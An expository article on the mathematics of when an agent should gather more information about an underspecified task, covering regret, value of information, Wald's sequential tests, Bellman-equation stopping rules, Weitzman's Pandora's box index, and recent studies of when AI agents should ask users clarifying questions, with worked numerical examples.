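# When an agent should gather more information about its task: optimal stopping, regret and value of information

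## The choice between asking and acting

People rarely specify a task in full when they hand it to someone else. A manager who asks for "the quarterly revenue report" may leave open which quarters, which currency and which subsidiaries. Whoever takes on the work, a colleague or a software agent, can act on a best guess or first find out more by asking the manager, searching old files or trying out part of the job. All of these take time, effort or money. In decision theory, the agent compares what it expects to lose through a wrong guess with what it would have to spend to get better information.

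Three areas of mathematics deal with that comparison. Optimal stopping grew out of wartime quality control and concerns when to stop making observations that each use resources. Regret minimisation measures how far a choice falls short of the best choice in hindsight, on one task or over many. Value-of-information reasoning estimates what an answer is worth before the agent has it, and designers of planning systems use it to decide when a system should question its user. The three differ in what they assume and guarantee, but one small model is enough to state them all.

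### The model and an example

The *task specification* is what the user wants done, including the goals, preferences and constraints that determine how good an outcome is. The agent does not know the specification, so it holds a *belief* b, a probability distribution over a list of possible specifications. These are its *readings*, each written θ. It chooses among plans, written a, and U(a, θ) is the payoff of plan a if θ is the true reading. Before committing to a plan, the agent may make a *query*, which is any act that yields evidence about the true reading at a *query cost* c, measured in the same units as the payoff. After an answer, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the old probability of each reading by the probability of that answer under the reading and rescaling the results to sum to one. It then chooses again between making a query and committing to a plan.

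In the example of the manager's report, "quarterly" could mean fiscal or calendar quarters, because the company's fiscal year does not match the calendar year. The agent assigns probability 0.85 to the fiscal reading and can prepare either version. The right version is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. Each query checks a different earlier report made for the same manager, since checking the same file again could only repeat the first result. A query points to the true reading with probability 0.8, and the results are independent given the true reading. The cost of a query, c, is left unspecified for now.

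### Regret and the price of certainty

Write M(θ) for the best payoff that any plan could achieve under reading θ. The *regret* of plan a under θ is the shortfall

M(θ) − U(a, θ).

The statistician Leonard Savage used this formula in 1951, in a review of a book by Abraham Wald. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), he first called the quantity "loss" and only half-heartedly renamed it "regret" in 1954. Savage insisted on the subtraction because it leaves out the part of a bad result that no plan could have avoided. Without the subtraction, Wald's worst-case rule, applied to payoffs with the sign reversed, penalises an act for states of the world in which every act does badly. Savage pointed out that in some problems no amount of experimentation would then change what the agent does.

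The agent cannot compute its regret, because it does not know θ. It can compute the *expected regret* of a plan, which is the regret averaged over its current belief:

Σ b(θ) [M(θ) − U(a, θ)].

| Plan | Payoff if fiscal (0.85) | Payoff if calendar (0.15) | Expected payoff | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the fiscal version | 10 | 0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Prepare the calendar version | 0 | 10 | 1.5 | 8.5 |

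Information value starts from the other end. Let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best plan under belief b, here 8.5. A query has several possible answers, each of which would leave the agent with a different belief and perhaps a different best plan. The *value of information* of the query is the average of V over those later beliefs, minus V(b) now. It does not include the query cost, which the agent subtracts afterwards. The *value of perfect information* is the same quantity for an answer that reveals the true reading with certainty:

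Σ b(θ) M(θ) − V(b).

In the example a fully informed agent always earns 10, so perfect information is worth 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. That equals the expected regret of the fiscal plan, and the match is no accident. If a₀ is the best plan under the current belief, then

Σ b(θ) [M(θ) − U(a₀, θ)] = Σ b(θ) M(θ) − Σ b(θ) U(a₀, θ)

= Σ b(θ) M(θ) − V(b).

The first expression is the expected regret of a₀ and the last is the value of perfect information. *The expected value of perfect information in unrepeatable decision-making* (Boncompte Pons, 2018) gives the full proof and credits the result to a 1967 article by Szaniawski. The idea appeared earlier in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000; first published in 1961), which treats opportunity loss (another name for regret) and the value of information in one chapter. *Information Value Theory* (Howard, 1966) brought the same calculation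 to engineers.

Boncompte Pons also objects to how textbooks use the number. Her main example is a standard exercise about a company whose land has a one-in-four chance of holding oil. Drilling nets $700,000 if there is oil and loses $100,000 if there is none, while another firm offers $90,000 for the land. Drilling has the higher expected payoff, $100,000, and perfect information is valued at $142,500. She finds this valuation absurd, since drilling costs only $100,000 and shows whether there is oil.

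But the company that drills a dry hole has also lost the sale, so its regret is $190,000, and three quarters of that is exactly $142,500. The objection therefore fails as she states it. She also has a more general worry that is harder to dismiss, which is that an expected value describes the average of many repetitions, and the manager drills once. The usual reply is to include the dislike of risk in the payoffs, and she reports that two common ways of doing so lower the $142,500 to about $113,000 and about $82,000. Similarly, for an agent with a single report to write, 1.5 is a sensible value for the information only if the payoffs of 10 and 0 already reflect how much the manager minds a wrong report.

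### Do people ask when expected regret is high?

There is some evidence that people roughly follow expected regret when choosing whether to ask or act. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) built a model of clarification questions based on expected regret and compared it with human choices. In a typical scenario, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list everything, list only one kind of drink, such as cocktails, or ask what the customer wants. In the model, the right short list earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The full list earns 1 − δ whatever the customer wants, where δ is the penalty for reciting it.

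Let ε be the probability of the less likely goal. The expected regret of the best direct answer is then the smaller of ε and δ. Uncertainty therefore matters only when δ, the regret of the safe answer, is large. (The agent with the quarterly report may also have a safe answer, if it can prepare both versions.) In the model, the probability of asking rises smoothly with the expected regret of the best direct answer, with no sharp threshold.

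Tsvilodub and colleagues had 125 participants pick a reply in scenarios with two or four options of each kind. When the list of options was long, participants asked more clarification questions if they were less certain of the customer's goal (an effect of 1.58 on the log-odds scale, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 2.48). When the list was short, uncertainty had no credible effect on questions (−0.21, interval −0.99 to 0.58), and uncertain participants more often listed every option. One would expect this pattern from the smaller of ε and δ.

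Their second experiment fits less well. Participants rated how likely they would be to take various actions after a request such as fetching a pot from "the cabinet", in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Moving from no uncertainty to two possibilities raised the rating for asking a clarification question by about 20 points out of 100, but a third possibility didn't measurably raise it further. Yet if all the cabinets are equally likely, the third raises the chance of opening the wrong one first from one half to two thirds, and expected regret rises with it. Making mistakes more serious raised the rating by only about 4.5 points. Participants seem to have followed something closer to "if unsure, ask" than a careful weighing of losses, although they did become less willing to act directly with each added possibility. Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted their model to the first experiment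 only.

### What one answer changes

A bartender can usually settle the matter by asking the customer. Looking at an old report provides only weak evidence, so the value of perfect information can overstate the benefit of checking it.

Suppose the agent opens one earlier report and finds calendar quarters. Under the fiscal reading this happens with probability 0.2, and under the calendar reading with probability 0.8. Bayes' rule gives

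P(fiscal | "calendar") = (0.85 × 0.2) / (0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8) = 0.17 / 0.29 ≈ 0.59.

The agent is much less sure than it was, but the fiscal version is still the better choice. If the old report had used fiscal quarters, the belief would have risen to about 0.96. Either way the agent prepares the fiscal version, as it would have without looking, so the value of this one query is zero.

De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that, in general, information has zero value exactly when some plan that is best now would remain best after every possible answer. In the report example, this means that the agent's belief in "fiscal" would stay at 0.5 or above whatever the answer. In their own example, a compromise plan has a payoff of 2 in either of two states. One specialised plan has a payoff of 3 in the first state, another has a payoff of 2.5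 in the second, and each has a payoff of zero in the other state. The compromise is best whenever the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5, so an agent in the middle of that range gains nothing from evidence too weak to move its belief outside it.

By contrast, a single look at an old report would be worth 3 to an undecided agent, with a belief of 0.5 in each reading, because the agent would follow whatever it found and be right 80% of the time instead of 50%. The same report, with the same accuracy, is worth nothing to the more confident agent.

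The query has zero value even though it reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy, by about 0.15 bits on average. This reduction does not help with the task because the expected regret of the best plan stays at 1.5 on average. The expected regret falls to about 0.42 after a "fiscal" answer (probability 0.71) and rises to about 4.14 after a "calendar" answer (probability 0.29). In general, the value of a query equals the expected fall in the value of perfect information, and here that fall is zero.

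### Whether, which and when

An agent choosing between asking and acting must decide whether to query at all, which query to make, and when to stop. These decisions are easy to confuse, and a rule that works well for one can work poorly for another.

When an agent is deciding whether to gather more information, the value of perfect information can quickly rule it out. For the agent with the report, no query or series of queries is worth more than 1.5, because no evidence is better than certainty. If a single look costs more than that, the agent should act at once. A cost below 1.5 doesn't show that a look is worthwhile, because a look can be worthless, as the first one was.

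The choice of query depends on how each one could change the agent's decision and how much effort it takes. If the manager would answer a direct question truthfully and unambiguously, asking it is worth the full 1.5 before subtracting the effort, and reading one old report is worth zero. An agent that picked the source requiring the least effort, or the fastest one, would read the old reports. Whether that is a mistake depends on how many reports it is prepared to read.

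Whether the first look is worth taking depends on whether the agent can look again. If two earlier reports both use calendar quarters, the belief in "fiscal" falls to about 0.26 and the agent should switch plans. The two looks together are worth 0.62 before costs, though the first alone is worth nothing. Any rule that evaluates each query separately will miss this combined value. A *stopping rule* can account for it because it covers the whole series of queries, specifying whether to query again or act after each history of answers.

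Wald worked out the first famous rule of this type during the Second World War. Giocoli tells how Garret Schuyler, a captain in the US Navy, complained in early 1943 that statisticians wanted thousands of test rounds when an experienced ordnance expert could often see the result after a few hundred. Two economists, Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman, guessed that a test could stop early without making more errors, and by April Wald had devised one. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or makes another observation, so the number of observations depends on the results. Wartime secrecy delayed publication until 1945, when *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the method. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that, for two simple hypotheses, no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average,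 whichever hypothesis is true. The agent with the report can likewise choose one version, choose the other, or gather more information.

### One task or many

So far regret has belonged to a single task. Much of the literature on learning algorithms uses the word for a sum: over T tasks, with reading θₜ and plan aₜ on task t, total regret is

Σₜ [M(θₜ) − U(aₜ, θₜ)].

*Bayesian regret* is this total averaged over the prior, the agent's belief before the first task. The two uses lead to different advice because an answer the agent gets on one task may still apply to the next.

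*Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) shows that every possible piece of information is worth at least as much in one decision problem as in another exactly when the first problem amounts to the second plus a separate, parallel decision whose payoff is added on. Suppose the manager wants twelve quarterly reports, for twelve subsidiaries, all on the same unknown convention and all due at once. Perfect information is now worth 12 × 1.5 = 18, so a question that isn't worth asking for one report may be worth asking for all twelve. The single look at an old file is still worth zero, because it adds nothing to any of the reports.

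If the reports are due one after another, and the manager reveals the right convention on receiving the first, an agent that guesses "fiscal" risks only one wrong report, because it then knows the answer for the other eleven. Its expected total regret is 1.5, so knowing the convention in advance is worth 1.5, the same as for a single report. The first report gives the agent the information it would have got by asking. Unlike an agent with a single task, an agent with many can use what it learns from a mistake, so it has to count what it would learn by acting before it decides whether a question is worth asking.

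## Optimal stopping on a single task

An agent with only one task can't use the answer to a question on later tasks, so asking has to be worthwhile for that task alone. It also can't judge its queries one at a time, as the old files showed. Optimal stopping is the mathematics of finding the best rule for when such an agent should stop gathering information.

### The Bellman equation for querying

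Let W(b) be the expected payoff, after all future query costs, of an agent that holds belief b and chooses as well as possible from then on. If the agent acts now, it gets V(b), the expected payoff of its best plan. If it queries, it pays c, receives some answer o with probability P(o | b), and moves to the updated belief bₒ, where it faces the same choice again. So

W(b) = max { V(b), −c + Σₒ P(o | b) W(bₒ) }.

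This is a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. The second term is the *continuation value*, the expected payoff of querying once more and then behaving optimally, net of query costs. The best stopping rule is to query whenever the continuation value is higher than V(b) and to act otherwise. Money or time already spent on queries doesn't appear in the equation, so it doesn't affect whether to query again.

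W is on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't give its value directly. One way to solve it is backward induction, which limits the number of queries and works out the best choice when none are left, then when one is left, and so on. In the manager's report example with c = 0.3, an agent with one query left and a belief in "fiscal" between 0.2 and 0.8 would follow the answer and be right 80% of the time, for an expected net payoff of 8 − 0.3 = 7.7. Acting at once has a higher expected payoff if the belief is above 0.77 or below 0.23. An agent with a belief of 0.85 therefore acts at once, with an expected payoff of 8.5.

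With two queries left, the agent at 0.85 should start looking. It finds "fiscal" with probability 0.71 and stops at a belief of about 0.96. Otherwise it drops to 0.59, where the last query is worth making:

−0.3 + 0.71 × 9.58 + 0.29 × 7.7 ≈ 8.73.

The figure rises to 8.77 with three queries allowed and to 8.90 with four. It approaches about 8.98 as the limit increases further.

### Why two thresholds are enough

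Wald's wartime test already had the form of the solution. The tester tracks the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, and stops when it passes an upper or lower limit. Wald derived the limits from the error rates the tester will tolerate. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead assigned a cost to each wrong action and to sampling, and looked for the rule with the best overall result. They solved the problem explicitly for two actions, random sampling and a constant cost per observation, which is the situation of the agent with the report.

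QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem*, an online lecture with code, contains a short proof that the solution is a pair of thresholds. It uses losses, but the argument is the same for payoffs. Put the belief in "fiscal" on a line from 0 to 1. Preparing the fiscal version pays 10b, a straight line rising to the right, and preparing the calendar version pays 10(1 − b), a straight line falling to the right. The continuation value is a curve with two useful properties:

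- At both ends it equals 10 − c, because an agent that is already certain learns nothing and still pays for the query.
- It is convex, meaning that it sags in the middle. An agent whose belief is a mixture of two others can't expect more than the average of what it would get at those two, since finding out which of them is right could only help.

Subtracting the line 10b from the curve leaves a convex function that equals −c at b = 1. Because the function is convex and negative there, it can rise above zero only once as b decreases, so there is a single point below which the agent is no longer sure enough to prepare the fiscal version. The same argument from the other end gives a single point for the calendar version, and the agent queries between the two points. If the query cost is high enough, this middle range disappears and the agent always acts.

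Wald and Wolfowitz (1950), in *Bayes Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, describe this kind of convexity as the basis of their earlier proof that Wald's test is optimal. The two rules are the same test because, by Bayes' rule, the current odds are the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a threshold on the belief is also a limit on the ratio. In the report example, each "fiscal" file multiplies the odds by 4 and each "calendar" file divides them by 4, so the agent only needs to remember the difference between the two counts.

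With three possible readings of the task, the agent's belief is a point in a triangle instead of on a line. Each plan still has a convex region of beliefs in which the agent should stop and carry it out, but the region's borders can be curved, and two numbers are no longer enough to describe the rule.

### The manager's report, solved

The table gives the solution for c = 0.3 with no limit on the number of files. The first column is the number of "fiscal" files found minus the number of "calendar" files.

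| Difference | Belief in "fiscal" | Payoff of acting now | Continuation value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.958 | 9.58 | 9.38 | Prepare the fiscal version |
| 0 | 0.850 | 8.50 | 8.98 | Query |
| −1 | 0.586 | 5.86 | 8.54 | Query |
| −2 | 0.262 | 7.38 | 8.67 | Query |
| −3 | 0.081 | 9.19 | 9.21 | Query |
| −4 | 0.022 | 9.78 | 9.49 | Prepare the calendar version |

The agent should query when its belief is 0.85 and stop when its belief reaches about 0.96 or falls to about 0.02. Each row's value is calculated from the values in neighbouring rows. For instance, the continuation value at 0.85 is −0.3 + 0.71 × 9.58 + 0.29 × 8.54, or about 8.98.

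We can check that number independently. Under this rule the agent ends up with the right version 96.0% of the time and opens 2.08 files on average, so it earns 9.60 − 0.3 × 2.08 ≈ 8.98. Compared with acting at once, opening files adds 1.10 to the payoff and subtracts 0.62, for a net gain of about 0.48. Perfect information would have added 1.50.

Search length varies a lot around the average of 2.08. In 71% of cases the first file agrees with the initial guess and the agent stops. The long searches come after a "calendar" file, when the agent is close to undecided and further files are most valuable.

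The exact thresholds are about 0.92 and 0.08. The agent stops at 0.958 and 0.022 because those are the first beliefs outside the thresholds that it can reach when it starts from 0.85 and each answer changes the odds by a factor of 4. At −3 its belief is 0.081, just above the lower threshold, so stopping there instead of querying again would lose only 0.02.

An agent using a one-step rule, which queries only if a single further query has positive net value, would have acted at 0.85 and missed the whole gain of 0.48. All these figures depend on 0.85 and 0.8 being the right probabilities.

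### What moves the thresholds

In the report example, the best stopping rule depends only on the ratio of query cost to stakes. If a right version is worth 30 and a file costs 0.3, the agent should follow the same rule as if the stakes were 10 and the cost 0.1. The next table keeps the stakes at 10 and varies the cost.

| Query cost | Stops when belief reaches | Files opened on average | Right version | Net payoff |
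|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 or 0.022 | 3.71 | 98.8% | 9.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.958 or 0.022 | 2.08 | 96.0% | 8.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.958 or 0.081 | 1.85 | 95.3% | 8.60 |
| 0.6 | Acts at once | 0 | 85.0% | 8.50 |

An agent with a belief of 0.85 should stop querying once the cost c of a query reaches about 0.56, though a less certain agent should still query at that cost. No agent should query once c reaches 3, which is the value of a single file to an agent that is exactly undecided. QuantEcon proves more generally that no belief justifies a query once the cost is at least as high as the largest value that a single query has at any belief. This result is useful because it doesn't require a Bellman equation.

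In QuantEcon's example, a wrong decision carries a loss of 25 in either direction, each observation carries a loss of 1.25, and the decision maker samples while the belief is between 0.256 and 0.794. Doubling the loss per observation cuts the average number of observations from 3.34 to 1.49 for a decision maker who starts undecided. Doubling the loss from one of the two errors moves both thresholds in the same direction. When wrongly accepting the second hypothesis carries a loss of 50, the upper threshold rises to 0.899 and the lower one to 0.302, so the decision maker needs more evidence to accept the second hypothesis and less to accept the first. Likewise, if a manager would be far more annoyed by a wrong calendar report than by a wrong fiscal one, an agent should need more evidence before preparing the calendar report.

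More accurate answers widen the range of beliefs in which a query is worthwhile. If old files pointed to the right reading 90% of the time, the agent with a belief of 0.85 would expect a net payoff of 9.36 after checking about 1.5 files on average. If they were right only 60% of the time, it should act without checking any, although a file would still be worth 0.3 to an undecided agent.

A deadline narrows the range of beliefs in which the agent should query, as the backward induction showed. With one query left, the agent queries when its belief is between 0.23 and 0.77, and with unlimited queries, between 0.08 and 0.92. So an agent should accept less confidence as its deadline approaches, even if the penalty for reading each file stays the same. Without a deadline, the thresholds stay fixed because the agent's prospects depend only on its current belief.

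### When the agent does not know how much is at stake

Constant thresholds can lead to odd behaviour. Suppose the agent opens six files and finds three of each kind. Its belief is back at its starting value of exactly 0.85, so the policy in the table is to query again. The same would be true after sixty files split evenly. By then a sensible person would suspect that the manager accepts either convention, but the agent can't conclude this because its model fixes the loss from a wrong version at 10.

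*Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) studies the case where an agent must learn how much two options differ in value as well as which is better. The agent watches a noisy signal of each option's value, at a constant cost per unit of time, before choosing one. In one version of the model, it knows the size of the difference but not which option is better, and the best rule has constant thresholds, as in Wald's problem. In the other version, the agent's prior for each option's value is a normal distribution, so the difference could be large, small or practically zero.

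In the second version the agent should stop once the expected difference between the options exceeds a threshold that falls strictly over time and approaches zero. If the signals are still close together after a long wait, an agent that knows the stakes puts this down to noise and carries on. An agent that doesn't know them concludes that the options are probably about equally good, so choosing the wrong one would cost little and more evidence isn't worth paying for. There is no exact formula for the threshold, but Fudenberg and colleagues found that this one comes close in numerical tests:

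k(t) ≈ 1 / [2cα² (1/σ₀² + t/α²)²],

where t is the time spent so far, α is the noise in the signal and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the prior. With c = 0.05 and α = σ₀ = 1, this gives 10 at the start, 2.5 after one unit of time and 0.1 after nine.

Slow decisions should therefore be less accurate on average than fast ones, provided the agent's prior is correct. More time gives the agent more information, but the decisions that take long are mostly the close ones. Fudenberg and colleagues found a pattern consistent with their model in data from an earlier choice experiment, where people chose faster when they picked the option usually chosen from that pair. Constant thresholds predict no such difference. The cause of this behavior remains unsettled, because the researchers also prove that practically any pattern of thresholds is optimal for some query cost that varies over time. Falling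 thresholds alone therefore can't show that someone was unsure of the stakes.

In this model, an agent that minimises expected regret plus query costs stops at the same moments as one that maximises expected payoff net of those costs. Herman Chernoff had studied the first objective, where regret is the amount by which the better option beats the one the agent chose. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the two objectives differ only by a constant that no stopping rule can affect.

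### Choosing among different sources

So far every query has been of the same kind. If the agent could also search an archive or ask a colleague, the Bellman equation would have one continuation value for each possible query, and the agent would choose the query with the largest. The equation still holds, but it quickly becomes laborious to solve because the best first query depends on everything that might follow. One important special case has a very simple solution.

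In the problem that the economist Martin Weitzman called Pandora's box, an agent faces several closed boxes, each with a known opening cost and a known distribution of rewards. Opening a box reveals its reward exactly. The agent can stop at any time and take the best reward it has found. *The Gittins Index* (2025) emphasises that the agent keeps only that reward, however many boxes it has paid to open.

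Weitzman's solution gives each box a *reservation value*, the number g that solves

E[max(0, v − g)] = c,

where v is the unknown reward and c the cost of opening. The left side is the expected improvement from opening the box if the agent already has g in hand. At the reservation value, the improvement just covers the cost. The rule is to open the box with the highest reservation value, and to stop once the best reward found is at least as high as every remaining reservation value.

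Suppose the agent wants an old report to use as a template and has two places to look.

| Source | Cost of searching | What it may hold | Mean | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared folder | 0.5 | A template worth 7 or 5, equally likely | 6 | 6 |
| Archive | 1 | A template worth 12 with probability 0.25, otherwise nothing | 3 | 8 |

For the folder, ½(7 − g) = 0.5 gives g = 6. For the archive, ¼(12 − g) = 1 gives g = 8. The archive has the higher g, so the agent should search it first, although searching it costs twice as much and its average value is half the folder's. The agent stops if it finds the good template and otherwise searches the folder. This order is worth −1 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 5.5 = 6.125. Starting with the folder is worth 6, because the agent will still want to search the archive whatever it finds in the folder. Starting with the archive gives it a one-in-four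 chance of not having to search the folder.

A common shortcut is to rank sources by expected improvement per unit of cost. Here that puts the folder (12) above the archive (3), which is the wrong order. The loss is small in this example, but *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that the shortcut can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it spends too much on low-cost sources of little value.

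The reservation value is one version of the *Gittins index*, a number for each option that depends only on that option's own costs and prospects. In problems where such an index works, an agent can rank the options by calculating the index for each one separately, without considering combinations. *Schedules and Prioritization* (2026) derives Weitzman's rule from a more general way of valuing uncertain rewards, of which averaging by probability is one case. The derivation relies on the fact that opening a box becomes less attractive the more the agent already has, and stops being attractive when that amount reaches the box's reservation value.

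The rule is exact only if the rewards are independent. For example, with the same costs and probabilities as in the table, the archive might never hold the good template when the folder's is worth 5, and hold it half the time when the folder's is worth 7. The reservation values would be unchanged, so the rule would still start with the archive. But starting with the folder would have a higher expected value, 6.25 rather than 5.875, because the agent would learn whether the archive is worth searching.

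The agent must also open a box before taking what is inside. If it could use the folder's template unseen, it would search the archive first and use that template if the search failed. It would save the 0.5 and expect 6.5.

Clarifying a task usually breaks both conditions of Weitzman's rule. Two old files that bear on the same interpretation of the task have correlated contents, and an agent can always act on its best guess without asking anyone. The rule therefore suits an agent looking for the best of several unrelated options, such as templates or suppliers, but it is only a rule of thumb for questions about what the user wants.

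The index may still be a good heuristic when problems are correlated. Xie and colleagues tested it on such problems in Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm looks for the best setting of a system and each trial takes a lot of time or money. They recalculated the index from the updated belief after each trial. The method matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of moderate size and difficulty, and did about as well as they did on very easy or very hard ones. These results come from tuning problems, where the best choice is one of very many points, and may not carry over to a short exchange with a user.

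### Deciding the number of questions in advance

Many systems ask a set number of questions and then start the task, instead of deciding after each answer whether to ask another. Such a plan can never beat the best sequential rule, because it is itself a sequential rule that ignores the answers until the last one arrives.

For the report, an agent does much better if it decides after each file whether to open another. If it must decide in advance how many files to open, it does best with two, for a net payoff of 8.52, hardly better than the 8.50 from acting at once. The sequential rule opens 2.08 files on average and has a net payoff of 8.98. The sequential agent is right 96% of the time instead of 91%, with almost the same number of files, because it stops after one file when that file confirms its guess and opens more when the files disagree.

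QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules* makes the same comparison for Wald's problem, with a loss of 100 for either error and 1.25 for each observation. The best fixed plan takes 8 observations and has an expected loss of 18.33. The sequential rule takes 7.54 on average, and its expected loss is about 12.3.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, studied the fixed version for language models that write something on a user's behalf, such as an email or a travel plan. The user has n yes-or-no preferences that the request leaves open. Users come from two groups, with opposite typical preferences, and any one preference departs from the group's pattern with probability p. The model knows these proportions but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about k of the preferences, guesses the rest, and writes. The user's utility is

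n − k − B,

where B is the number of wrong guesses, so answering one question costs the user as much as one wrong detail.

If the groups are equally large, asking one question is often worthwhile because the answer about one preference helps predict all the others. With ten open preferences, the formula gives one question a higher value than none as long as p is below one third. Above that, users follow their group too loosely for one answer to reveal much about the other preferences. Park and colleagues found that asking more than one question can be worthwhile when n is 30, the groups are moderately unequal and p is neither very low nor very high.

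Maximising average utility can serve users badly when they belong to a small group. Suppose 90% of users belong to the majority, everyone's preferences match their group's pattern, and six preferences are open. If the model asks nothing and writes for the majority, majority users get a utility of 6 and the others get 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everyone gets 5. Maximising the average therefore means not asking, which gives the minority a result that is wrong in every detail. With 30 open preferences, the average is 27 without asking and 29 with one question, so the model should ask. The expected payoff of a single task doesn't show whether a minority is consistently served badly, because the model treats each user as someone who probably belongs to the majority.

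Park and colleagues therefore also tried objectives that give extra weight to users who do badly. They used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, treated each person's top two as liked, and set the penalty for a question at 0.3 of the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, while asking one or two was no better than asking none. As the objective gave more weight to users who did badly, the best number of questions rose to nine and then to all ten.

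That pattern depends on questions placing little burden on the user. In the theoretical model, where a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does, increasing aversion to inequality first raises the best number of questions and eventually, for any p above zero, lowers it. A user who answers every question gets a perfect result but has a utility of zero.

Park and colleagues leave conversations with several rounds to future work. In their setting, a model that could read each answer before deciding whether to ask another question would do at least as well, by the same argument as for the report. But users may mind being interrupted more than they mind the number of questions, which would favor a fixed list, since one message with four questions interrupts them only once. The utility n − k − B subtracts for each question separately, so it doesn't reward grouping them. It also leaves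 out the time the model spends waiting for the user to reply.

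## Stopping rules for agents that can also search, work or wait

The agent with the old files could make only one kind of query, always got a result and had nothing else to do. Most agents can also look for the missing information themselves, ask a manager, who may not be free to answer, or carry on with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a stopping model with all of these options.

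In each period, the agent can make one search, do one unit of *independent work* (work that doesn't depend on the missing information), or wait. For the quarterly report, collecting the monthly figures is independent work, but grouping them into quarters isn't. The task is complete once the agent has finished the independent work and obtained the missing information from either source.

The person who can answer is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. The agent must submit its question before it knows whether the person is there. The question then stays pending, and the agent can work or search in the meantime. If a search succeeds first, the agent withdraws the question. There are four costs:

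- w for every period in which the task is unfinished
- c for every search
- κ for submitting a question, which represents the interruption
- η for every answer, which represents the person's time

A withdrawn question costs κ but not η. The best rule minimizes expected total cost and can be found, as before, with a Bellman equation.

### How failed searches change the odds

In this model, a search either finds the answer, which settles the question, or finds nothing, whereas an old file always provided some evidence but never certainty. The records contain the answer with probability p, and if they do, each search finds it with probability α.

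After k failed searches there are two possibilities. The records may contain the answer and all k searches missed it, which has probability p(1 − α)ᵏ. Or the records don't contain it, which has probability 1 − p. By Bayes' rule,

P(in the records | k failures) = p(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

Multiplying by α gives the probability that the next search succeeds:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ].

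Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there, so q(k) falls towards zero. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, it starts at 0.30 and falls to 0.21 after one failure and 0.14 after two.

A realistic value of p depends on what information is missing. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools to handle retail and airline requests from simulated customers. In 89.1% of them, the missing information was a fact the agent could look up, such as the state of a booking or the company's rules. In the other 10.9%, only the user could supply it. So p is often high in customer service, but it is zero for a preference that nobody wrote down.

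### When to stop searching and ask

Suppose the agent has finished its independent work, so that only the missing answer holds it up. Wang and colleagues prove that such an agent needs to keep track only of its number of failed searches, and that its best rule has two thresholds. Before asking, it searches until the failures reach the first threshold and then submits its question. While the question is pending and the person is away, it should search again exactly when

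q(k)(η + w/a) > c.

The left side is the expected saving from one more search. If the search succeeds, the agent avoids the answer fee η and an average wait of 1/a periods, each of which costs w. q(k) falls with every failure, so the inequality eventually stops holding, which gives the second threshold.

In the example, w = η = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, so a successful search saves 3.

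| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected saving from searching while the question is pending | Highest submission fee at which the agent should ask now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.214 | 0.64 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.41 | 5.96 |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.24 | 11.72 |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.13 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.07 | 46.13 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 0.03 | 93.07 |

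A search costs 0.1, so an agent with a pending question keeps searching until five searches have failed. An agent that has not yet asked should ask at once if the submission fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

When the fee for asking is 3, asking at once has an expected total cost of 5.48, while searching once and asking only if the search fails has an expected total cost of 5.06. When the fee is 1.5, the expected costs are 3.98 and 4.01, so asking at once is slightly better.

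Either threshold can be higher, depending on the fee. With a low fee, the agent asks first and searches while it waits. With a fee of 60, it searches past the point at which an agent with a pending question would give up, because a successful search would save the fee, which the other agent has already paid.

Searching is more attractive when the person is rarely available. If a were 0.1 instead of 0.5, a successful search would save 11 instead of 3, and the agent with a pending question would keep searching until seven searches had failed.

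Both thresholds come from looking only one search ahead. This works here because each failed search makes the next one less promising, so if one more search isn't worth doing now, no later one will be. Looking one step ahead failed for the old files, where the first file was worthless alone but valuable together with a second.

### Other work can bring the question forward

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can lead an agent to ask its question sooner. They assume that one search establishes whether the records contain the answer (α = 1). With w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1 and a = p = 0.5, the expected costs are as follows.

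| Independent work left | Search first, ask only if the search fails | Ask first, search only if the person is away | Ask first, never search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 | 4.00 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 | 4.00 |

The agent should search first if it has no work left, but ask first if it has one unit left. The extra unit adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking first.

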